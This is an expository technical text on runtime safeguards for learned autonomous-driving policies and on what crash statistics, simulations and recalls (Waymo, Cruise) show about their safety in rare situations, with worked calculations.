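A learned driving policy will sometimes reach states it can't handle, however it was trained. Developers can add safeguards that operate while the car is driving. These safeguards have to detect such states, correct the policy's action and, if no correction is good enough, stop the car somewhere safe.

### Disagreement between networks

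A driving network produces a path for any input, and the path itself doesn't show whether the input was unusual. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) use disagreement between several networks as a warning. All the networks learn from the same expert driving, but each starts from different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the data. Their paths tend to differ in unfamiliar scenes because the training data push them towards the same path only in familiar ones.

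Network $k$ gives each possible path $y$ a score, $\log q_k(y\mid x)$, which is higher the more likely an expert would be to drive that path after observing $x$. The warning signal is the variance of the scores across the networks:

$$u(y)=\mathrm{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big]$$

Suppose three networks score a path that cuts across an unfamiliar bend at $-1$, $-9$ and $-8$, and a path that follows the bend at $-3$, $-4$ and $-3$. The variance is 12.7 for cutting across and 0.2 for following the bend. A car that used only the network with the $-1$ score would cut across. Filos and colleagues instead choose the path whose worst score is highest:

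$$\max_y\ \min_k\ \log q_k(y\mid x)$$

The worst scores are $-9$ and $-4$, so the car follows the bend.

The planners were trained in one town in the CARLA simulator and tested on road layouts not found in that town. The table shows the percentage of drives that reached the destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
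| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Several networks, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Several networks, worst score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The improvement on unusual turns is about as large as the uncertainty in the results. The improvements on hills and roundabouts are clearer, though the best planner still failed on most roundabouts.

To test the warning signal, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes per method that ended in a crash and checked the signal four seconds before the crash. Disagreement was a useful predictor, while a single network's own score was not. Four seconds is a long time for a correction, since a car travelling at 20 m/s can stop in 2.5 seconds by braking at 8 m/s². They suggest that when careful planning isn't enough, the car hand over to a human driver or a safe default policy. In their adaptive version, the car requests a demonstration from an expert when disagreement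 is high and learns from it, but a driverless car has no expert on board.

Unfamiliar roads are only part of the problem. Cui, Jha and colleagues, in *iPrism*, tested the same kind of planner in simulated emergencies, including dangerous cut-ins and sudden slowing ahead, and found that it performed poorly. They added a controller that brakes or accelerates to keep escape routes open. It measures risk as

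$$\frac{T_0-T}{T_0}$$

where $T$ is the volume of states that the car can safely reach in the next few seconds and $T_0$ is what that volume would be without other vehicles. If the other vehicles leave only a fifth of the escape routes open, the risk is 0.8. The controller prevented 72.7 per cent of the crashes that the planner could not avoid by itself.

This measure resembles Heim and colleagues' safety measure, the volume of actions that keep a system viable. It reflects physical danger whether or not the scene is familiar. On average, it gave 3.69 seconds to prevent an accident, compared with 0.83 seconds for time to collision. But the calculation requires the other vehicles' future paths, which a car on the road can only predict.

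### What detectors achieve in 2026

Many detectors measure how unusual a single network's internal signals are compared with those it produced during training. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested this approach on VAD, a planner that drives from camera images. They counted a plan as a failure if it differed from the human driver's path by more than 2 metres on average over three seconds, or would have hit a road user that the human avoided. By this definition, VAD failed in 1,606 of 5,119 recorded moments, or 31 per cent.

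A detector's score is the chance that it gives a stronger warning for a randomly chosen failure than for a randomly chosen success. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Two measures of unusualness, one based on the front camera and the other on VAD's internal top-down view, scored 0.50 and 0.53, so they were almost useless for predicting which plans would fail.

Detectors trained on labelled failures did much better. One that used VAD's internal planning signals scored 0.84, and another that used only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path scored 0.90. Adding the internal signals to the second detector brought no measurable improvement. Unusualness was more informative for another network, which maps the lanes around the car, and scored up to 0.73, so the VAD result doesn't rule out novelty detection in general.

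A score of 0.90 still leaves many failures undetected. When Advani and colleagues set aside the 20 per cent of VAD's plans with the highest warnings, the failure rate among the rest was 17 per cent. The detector would therefore have let through about 700 of the 1,606 failures.

The scores also depend on what counts as a failure. Many of the differences from the human's path were only differences in speed or timing. When failure meant a planned path that came within a metre of another road user, the scores fell to about 0.70. When it meant a planned path that ended pointing more than 10 degrees away from the human's direction, the best detector scored 0.93. But the detectors had mostly learned to tell turning from going straight. Knowing only whether the car had been told to turn gave a score of 0.80, and on strongly curved paths all the detectors were close to guessing.

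All these tests used recorded scenes, so they don't show whether a warning would come early enough to prevent a crash. They also don't cover everything a car needs to monitor. The 2025 review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* lists sensor data, context, the flow of data, and the model's response time and outputs. It also calls for monitoring over different time spans, because a light can fail in an instant while other conditions change over months.

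### Errors made with confidence

Several networks can agree on the same mistake. For example, they might all have learned from routine approaches to brake at 1 m/s² whatever the gap. If the car is 7.5 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 m/s, the variance between their outputs is zero, and the car hits the lorry at a closing speed of 9.2 m/s. Different starting weights make the networks more likely to learn different rules, but they all learn from the same data, so they can all be wrong in situations it leaves out.

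A detector of unusual inputs might miss this state too. The gap and the closing speed are each common on their own, so the detector may not flag the state unless it represents their combination. A detector trained on failures would need examples that resemble this state, and developers would have hardly any if they collected them only from routine driving.

Unusual inputs can also be harmless. Someone wearing a heavy parka in summer might trigger a novelty detector, although the car only needs to treat them like any other pedestrian. Slowing down slightly after such a false alarm does little harm, but an emergency stop on a motorway can cause a crash.

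### A formula for a safe distance

A safeguard can also check the car's distance and speed directly, without judging whether the policy is confused. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules for this purpose. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. For a car following another vehicle in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

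$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\ v_r\rho+\frac{a\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed of the car behind and $v_f$ is the speed of the vehicle in front. The formula assumes that the front vehicle suddenly brakes at $b_{\max}$. The car behind takes $\rho$ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to $a$, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder.

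Suppose a car is following a lorry, with both travelling at 15 m/s. The car takes one second to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at $b_{\min}=6$ m/s², while the lorry brakes at $b_{\max}=8$ m/s². The car covers 16 metres while responding and 24.1 metres while braking, and the lorry needs 14.1 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 26 metres. The careful driver from the opening example satisfies the rule by settling 30 metres behind the lorry, but the learned policy breaks it by settling at 17.5 metres.

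When the gap becomes too short, the car must make a *proper response*. It has the response time $\rho$ to react, and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the distance is safe again. If the learned policy's car holds its speed for the one-second response time and then brakes at 6 m/s², the distance is safe again after less than half a second of braking. The car has then slowed to about 12.8 m/s, and a gap of 17.9 metres is enough at that speed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the rules, explains that when two cars drive towards each other in the same lane, both must brake.

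The result depends heavily on the chosen values. If the car behind can be relied on to brake at only 4 m/s², the safe distance rises to 38 metres and the careful driver violates the rule too. Even with $b_{\min}=6$, that driver violates it for almost seven seconds while approaching the lorry, because the rule allows for an emergency stop that never happens. A safeguard that enforced the rule would have interrupted an ordinary approach. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want developers and regulators to agree on the values.

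RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It can't ensure that the car is never in one, since a car boxed in by traffic may have no way to avoid another driver's mistake. A car should allow for reasonable mistakes by others, but the guarantee holds only if they stay within certain limits. If a van pulls in 10 metres ahead, travelling 10 m/s slower, a car with a response time of one second closes the 10 metres before it starts braking. The car could follow the rules and still crash, although the van's driver would probably be at fault under them.

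The formula also needs correct distances and speeds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately and propose using at least two independent systems to detect each object. If all of these systems miss the lorry, the car cannot check whether it is keeping a safe distance.

### Overriding an action

A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the car's controls. It lets an action through if the action is safe by the filter's calculation and replaces it otherwise. One type uses a control barrier function, $h$, and changes the action as little as possible:

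$$\min_a\ \|a-\pi(s)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(s)\cdot\phi(s,a)\ge-\alpha h(s)$$

In the earlier lorry example, the filter would leave a command to brake at 1 m/s² unchanged at a gap of 50 metres, but raise it to 5.8 m/s² at 20 metres.

This calculation relies on the lorry holding a steady speed and the sensors measuring the gap accurately. If the sensors always overstate the gap by 5 metres, the filter acts as if the lorry were 5 metres further away than it is. The car can then hit the lorry without the filter detecting a violation.

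Another design switches to a separate controller when the learned policy's action might be unsafe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a car with two sets of controls, in which a learner drives until the instructor has to intervene. In the paper's system, a program calculates every position that a one-tenth-scale racing car could reach over a short period if it carried out the policy's action. If any of those positions overlaps an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, a simpler controller designed to avoid collisions takes over. The policy can be a neural network of any size, because the program analyses only the effects of its actions.

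Musau and colleagues assume that other cars keep their speed and direction for that short period. If a lorry travelling at 15 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² instead, it will be 4 metres short of its predicted position after one second and 16 metres short after two. RSS avoids this error by assuming hard braking from the start, but it intervenes more often. A designer could avoid the choice by always using the safe controller, but the car would then lose the benefit of the learned policy.

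### Bringing the car back to what the policy can handle

A filter may classify a state as safe even though the policy cannot handle it. After the filter prevents one collision and returns control to the policy, the car might get into danger again straight away. Guan and Li's method, *recoverability policy editing*, tries to bring the car back into the policy's feasible set, where the policy can continue safely without help. It corrects the policy only in the recoverable set, the states from which the car can return to the feasible set.

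Guan and Li first estimate the feasible set. They let the original policy drive in simulation. If a run ends without the car colliding or leaving the road, they label every state in it 1. If the policy fails, they label every state up to the failure 0. They then train a network, $F$, to predict these labels from the original model's internal signals.

A second network, $G$, estimates recoverability. In the theory, its value for a given correction policy is

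$$G(s)=\begin{cases}\beta^{\tau}&\text{if the car returns to the feasible set after }\tau\text{ steps without failing}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ is slightly below 1. With $\beta=0.99$, a return in 20 steps gives 0.82 and a return in 100 steps gives 0.37, so a higher value means a quicker recovery. Guan and Li train the correction by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for returning. As the correction improves, the car can return from more states and the estimated recoverable set grows.

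While the car is driving, its action is

$$\pi_r(s)=\pi(s)+g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

where $\pi$ is the original policy, $\delta$ is the learned correction and $g$ is a gate that is either 0 or 1. The gate opens when $F$ falls below 0.3 and $G$ is at least 0.1, and closes when $F$ rises above 0.9. The distance between 0.3 and 0.9 stops the gate from switching back and forth at small changes. Since training never changes the original policy's weights, the car drives exactly as before whenever the gate is closed.

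In one test, the car approached a red light at 7.7 m/s while another vehicle entered from the side. The original policy slowed down and hit the other vehicle. The edited policy opened the gate for three corrections, lasting 2.1 seconds in total. The car sped up slightly while moving away from the other vehicle, which a filter that could only brake could not have done, and passed with 53 centimetres to spare. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two corrections, the car crashed.

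They then compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded urban driving that also serves as a simulator. The original policy crashed or left the road in 244 of the scenarios.

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios kept safe | Unsafe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 |
| Recoverability policy editing | 117 of 244 (48.0%) | 1,451 of 1,464 (99.1%) | 140 |
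| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.5% | 871 of 1,464 (59.5%) | 726 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning repaired nearly as many failures as policy editing but created 593 new ones, compared with 13 for policy editing. Counting those 13, policy editing reduced the total number of unsafe scenarios by 43 per cent. Guan and Li report a reduction of 48 per cent, which counts only the original failures.

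Reinforcement learning was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it changed all of the policy's weights but trained only on scenarios in which the original policy had failed. Adding ordinary driving to the training scenarios might have preserved more of the policy's skill. The gated method, by contrast, can damage ordinary driving only where the gate opens, which happened in 5.8 per cent of the safe scenarios.

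The gate opened in 82.8 per cent of the unsafe scenarios, or about 202 of 244. The method therefore intervened in about 85 scenarios without preventing a failure. In the other 42 or so unsafe scenarios, it never intervened, either because $F$ gave no warning or because $G$ rated recovery as too unlikely. Some of these states may have been impossible to escape, but the results don't show how many.

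### Why the guarantee does not carry over

Guan and Li prove that the car never crashes under the edited policy if the feasible and recoverable sets are known exactly and every disturbance leaves the car in one of them. The gate opens as soon as the car leaves the feasible set. The best correction then brings the car back in finite time, and the original policy takes over in a state it can handle.

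In the nuPlan tests, networks estimate both sets from runs of limited length. A car that follows a lorry at 17.5 metres gets the label 1 if the lorry never brakes hard during the run, but the same state would get the label 0 if the lorry did. The exact feasible set requires the car to stay safe forever, whereas a label of 1 shows only that it stayed safe during one run.

An error in the estimated boundary matters more when the car has less room to brake. The weak policy in the earlier braking example needs 120 metres to stop from 20 m/s, while full braking needs 25. If $F$ put the boundary at 100 metres instead of 120, the gate would open a second late, but the car would still have 75 metres to spare. If a van stopped 26 metres ahead, however, full braking would have to begin within a twentieth of a second. At ten decisions a second, a delay of one decision would cause a crash. Even a perfect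 gate can't prevent a crash if the correction $\delta$ brakes too gently.

The proof also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, but other drivers are less predictable than that. Suppose that in some state the driver ahead brakes sharply 5 per cent of the time, and the policy then crashes. The exact theory allows only 0 or 1 for this state, but a network trained on many such cases would tend towards 0.95. Because this is above 0.9, the gate would close, treating a 5 per cent chance of a crash as safe. If $F$ works as a probability in this way, the gate opens only when the estimated chance of failure exceeds 70 per cent. Developers could choose stricter thresholds, but these would cause more interventions in safe driving.

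The other vehicles in the red-light test followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. On a real road, the driver entering from the side might also have sped up to go first, or braked on seeing the car accelerate.

### When the car has to stop

If neither the policy nor a correction can keep an automated car driving safely, the car is supposed to reach a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name is misleading, because the industry definition describes a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash but doesn't require the lowest possible risk. A stopped car is still unsafe if other vehicles can't avoid it.

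In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. There was no hard shoulder, so it stopped in the rain in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it, according to Waymo's crash report, which Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) summarises. After more than two minutes, an SUV steered round it and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

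A driver who comes off a ramp at 20 m/s and sees a stationary car 30 metres ahead has just enough room to stop on a dry road, where full braking takes 25 metres. On a road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², stopping takes 50 metres, so the driver has to change lanes. The Waymo car had removed its own risk of driving into something but had put other drivers in off-course states. Leaving at the next exit might have been safer, even though the car was not approved to drive there.

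A car that stopped too readily would often stop needlessly, sometimes on bends, bridges and ramps, where stopping can itself be dangerous. Suppose one minute of driving in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector flags 90 per cent of the dangerous minutes and 1 per cent of the others. In 10,000 minutes it would raise about 100 false alarms and usually one correct one. A car that stopped at every alarm would stop about once every 100 minutes, nearly always for no reason.

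Moving to a safer place can also be dangerous if the car has misunderstood what happened. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the events and its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Koopman combines their two reports into one timeline:

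| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing while the robotaxi accelerates towards it at 2.5 m/s |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane, and the robotaxi has reached 6.0 m/s |
| −2.9 | A human-driven car hits her in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's computer sends commands to brake and steer |
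| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 8.3 m/s |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The woman was crossing against the signal, and the driver who first hit her fled. But Exponent found that the robotaxi could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane. That fits a simple calculation, in which stopping from 8.2 m/s with full braking at 8 m/s² takes 4.2 metres and leaves 2.4 metres, or just under 0.3 seconds, for the system to respond. The system took more than half a second to send the braking command.

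The system had also missed an earlier warning. Almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, it predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision between them. But the software didn't consider collisions between other road users. It then lost track of her after the other car hit her, and braked only because something was in the road ahead.

After the robotaxi hit her, the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car responded by pulling over, as its designers intended, which would have been reasonable after a side impact. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so a monitor that checked only whether the components were working would have detected no problem.

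The robotaxi stopped because one of its wheels was spinning and the car wasn't moving as commanded. Quinn Emanuel's report indicates that it might otherwise have dragged the woman up to 30 metres. The software still hadn't recognised that someone was trapped, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. A check on the car's movement caught an error that its perception system had missed, but only after several seconds of dragging.

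Koopman argues that the car should have waited for permission from a remote assistant before moving. Assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping. A rule against moving after any collision with a person would have prevented the dragging, but staying still can also leave a person trapped. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a Waymo car ran over the foot of a teenager who had got out while it was moving. The car stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, according to Understanding AI, until emergency workers lifted it off.

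## What do tests and public roads show about safety in rare situations?

A crash like Cruise's shows how a safeguard can fail, but not how often. To find out, developers and regulators rely on miles driven and on tests, which usually produce averages. A rare situation can have little effect on an average even if the car handles it very badly.

### What a good average can hide

A fleet's crash rate, $r$, is the average of its rates in different situations, weighted by the share of its driving that takes place in each:

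$$r=\sum_i p_i\,r_i$$

Suppose a robotaxi has 80 per cent fewer crashes per mile than a human driver everywhere except in one situation, which makes up one mile in 100,000. In that situation it crashes 1,000 times as often as a human does on an average mile. If the human rate is 1, the robotaxi's rate is

$$0.99999\times0.2+0.00001\times1{,}000\approx0.21$$

It would still have 79 per cent fewer crashes overall, and replacing human drivers with it would prevent many injuries. But the remaining risk would fall heavily on particular people, such as road workers if the rare situation were a construction zone. The average also applies only to the mix of driving that produced it. If the company started a new service where the same situation came up ten times as often, the rate would rise from 0.21 to 0.30 with the same software.

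### How far a fleet must drive without a death

The best-known argument about test mileage comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. They asked how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

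$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. NHTSA estimated 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2024. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet needs

$$n=\frac{3}{1.2\times10^{-8}}=250\ \text{million miles}$$

without a death. Kalra and Paddock used an earlier rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover.

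Even a fleet whose true death rate was half the human rate would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22 per cent chance of covering 250 million miles without a death. One death raises the distance required to about 395 million miles, and two raise it to 525 million.

Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The crashes reported so far fit that remark. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault. Two of them, in San Francisco and Arizona, fall within the 271.3 million driverless miles that Waymo reports up to June 2026. Two fatal crashes in that distance are consistent with a rate of up to 2.3 per 100 million miles,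 nearly twice the national death rate. The comparison is rough, because the national rate includes freeways and counts deaths rather than the vehicles involved.

### When the software or the city changes

The rule of three assumes that the rate stays the same for all $n$ miles, but a software update can change it. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, according to Clubic. At that pace, 250 million miles would take 15 months, and Waymo updates its software much more often than that.

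A 2025 software update made Waymo's cars worse at dealing with school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's software also had features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features did not cause this problem until a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while children might still have been crossing.

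The fix came in a release dated 5 November, 11 weeks later. At the 2026 pace, the fleet would cover about 42 million miles in 11 weeks. If those were the only miles counted, having no deaths would rule out only death rates above 7.1 per 100 million miles, about six times the national rate. Ignoring all the earlier miles is too strict, since most of the software stays the same, but a developer who counts them needs evidence that the update has not made anything worse. The school-bus fault shows why such evidence is hard to get. After engineers changed one part of the system, an older part began to cause problems.

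The same problem arises when Waymo's cars enter a new city. They had driven 8.6 million miles in the Atlanta area by June 2026 without a crash that caused a serious injury. At the human rate that Waymo uses for comparison, we would expect about 1.9 such crashes over that distance. But human drivers would also have none about 15 per cent of the time, so this record doesn't yet show that Waymo's cars are safer there. Waymo's 67 million miles without a serious-injury crash in Los Angeles are much stronger evidence, but using them to predict safety in Atlanta assumes that the two cities pose similar problems. None of the five areas in the comparison gets much snow, so we would learn almost nothing about driving in snow from more miles there.

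### Tests that don't wait for rare events

Testing can produce rare situations much faster than ordinary driving does, but open-loop tests don't measure recovery. The version of ChauffeurNet trained only by imitation scored better on these tests, even though it never recovered from a bad approach to a bend.

Closed-loop simulation tests recovery, and in the NVIDIA study of growing datasets, closed-loop scores stopped improving long before open-loop scores did. However, a car can get a good closed-loop score either by recovering well or by rarely making mistakes. To measure recovery separately, the tester has to start the car in a bad state. The simulated skid tests did this, and even the best policy failed more often than it recovered.

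Closed-loop tests with realistic camera images are slow, because the simulator must generate new images after every action. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced the second version of the NAVSIM benchmark, offers a compromise:

1. The planner receives a recorded scene and plans a path, as in an open-loop test.
2. Before the test, software has generated images of what the car would see from other positions, headings and speeds nearby. The planner makes a new plan from each of these.
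3. The scores from the displaced positions count for more if they are close to where the planner's first path would have taken the car.

The test therefore scores a planner that tends to drift left mainly on how it continues from the left. The developers report that the scores explained about 80 per cent of the variation in planners' closed-loop results, compared with 70 per cent for the best earlier open-loop method. The Gigapixel planner's advantage over one trained on human paths appeared only when the planners started from the displaced positions, so ordinary open-loop scoring would have missed it. But the test allows only one correction after the first plan, so it can't capture an error that grows over many decisions, such as the shrinking gap to a lorry.

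Accelerated testing deals with danger that comes from other drivers. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, train the surrounding vehicles to behave dangerously much more often than real ones do. The calculation then corrects for this. If a sequence of manoeuvres $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ in the test, the estimated crash rate over $n$ tests is

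$$\hat r=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}c_j\,\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if test $j$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one real encounter in 100,000, and the test raises that to one in 10. Each crash after a cut-in then counts as only a ten-thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 tests contain 100 cut-ins and the car crashes in five of them, the estimate is one crash in 2 million encounters. Ordinary testing would need about 2 million encounters to see a single crash.

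Feng and colleagues report that their method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. They used it to test a real automated car on test tracks, with simulated vehicles around it. This kind of test measures whether a car can get out of trouble that others cause, but the result is a crash rate, not a separate score for recovery. The test also depends on a model of how often real drivers do dangerous things. If that model doesn't include police officers slowing all the lanes of a freeway, the test will never produce that situation.

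### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes the largest record of driverless cars on public roads. It compares the crashes it must report to NHTSA with police records of crashes involving human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human rates leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82 per cent fewer with any injury and 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag opened.

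The 95 per cent figure is based on three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo publishes 95 per cent confidence intervals for its results as charts. A standard calculation gives a reduction of 85 to 99 per cent for serious crashes and 79 to 85 per cent for all injury crashes. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but these intervals don't allow for any error in the human rate.

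The reduction varies with the type of crash. The table counts crashes in which anyone was injured.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

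Single-vehicle crashes include cars that run off the road, so they are the closest measure of loss of control. Waymo had almost none. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, in which the other vehicle usually hit the Waymo. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or opened an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and the blame was mixed or unclear in only four. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag opened. Human drivers would have had 13, but the difference is too small to be statistically significant.

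These figures are good evidence that the cars seldom cause ordinary crashes. They don't show whether the cars recover well from dangerous states or hardly ever enter them, because they leave out close calls that end safely. Waymo has released videos of its cars narrowly avoiding collisions, but the company chose which ones to release, so they can't be used to work out a success rate.

The comparison also depends on how many human crashes go unreported. Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes and raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The correction is reasonable, but Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit each city. The company also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. The crash in which a pickup truck fell from US 101 after a Waymo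 stopped near an entrance ramp would therefore not count, even if it had happened on a city street.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes reported between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. Counting only the crashes that passed this test, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often.

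That result was based on 64 Waymo crashes in almost 50 million miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. The crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At its average rate, it would be expected to have less than one crash over that distance, so a single crash could have completely changed the Austin figure.

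The IIHS judged the crashes independently, but the mileage data in its study came from Waymo, the only company that publishes enough of it. The study also ends before Waymo offered freeway rides. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that freeways account for 22 per cent of the crashes that human drivers report to the police. It adds that driverless cars often travel empty, which reduces injuries even if the number of collisions stays the same.

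Other critics object that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars without automatic braking. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some of these critics argue the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. It also reports Koopman's objection that dashboards of aggregate figures can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases. Waymo replies that a comparison with all drivers measures the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that nobody has reliable mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. Both points are fair, since a car can improve on the average driver and still be worse than a careful one at certain tasks.

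### School buses and flooded roads

Waymo recalled its fleet several times in 2025 and 2026 for failures that hardly appear in the injury figures. Because the company owns its cars and updates them remotely, a recall usually means new software or new limits on where the cars may drive.

The first known school-bus failure of this kind came on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. By mid-November Waymo had received 12 citations for the same fault. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and reported no collisions. But the Austin school district listed at least five violations after Waymo had told it about a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had worked. Most of the violations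 it is examining happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The flooding recall began on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. It had no permanent remedy when it filed the recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

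### Closed freeway lanes and California's ban

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron reported at the time, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, that the company's managers expected new kinds of rare situations there. The differences they discussed between freeways and other roads included construction and police activity, both of which later caused failures.

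On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to make its cars respond better to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and developed an update to correct both faults and make the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

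In the autumn, cars with the new software entered closed lanes again. In its filing for recall 26E086, Waymo listed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction zone on US 101. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing all traffic.

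California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A spokesman called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued testing with people behind the wheel. The new recall covers all 4,488 of its driverless cars. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy, and the only protection was to keep driverless cars off freeways.

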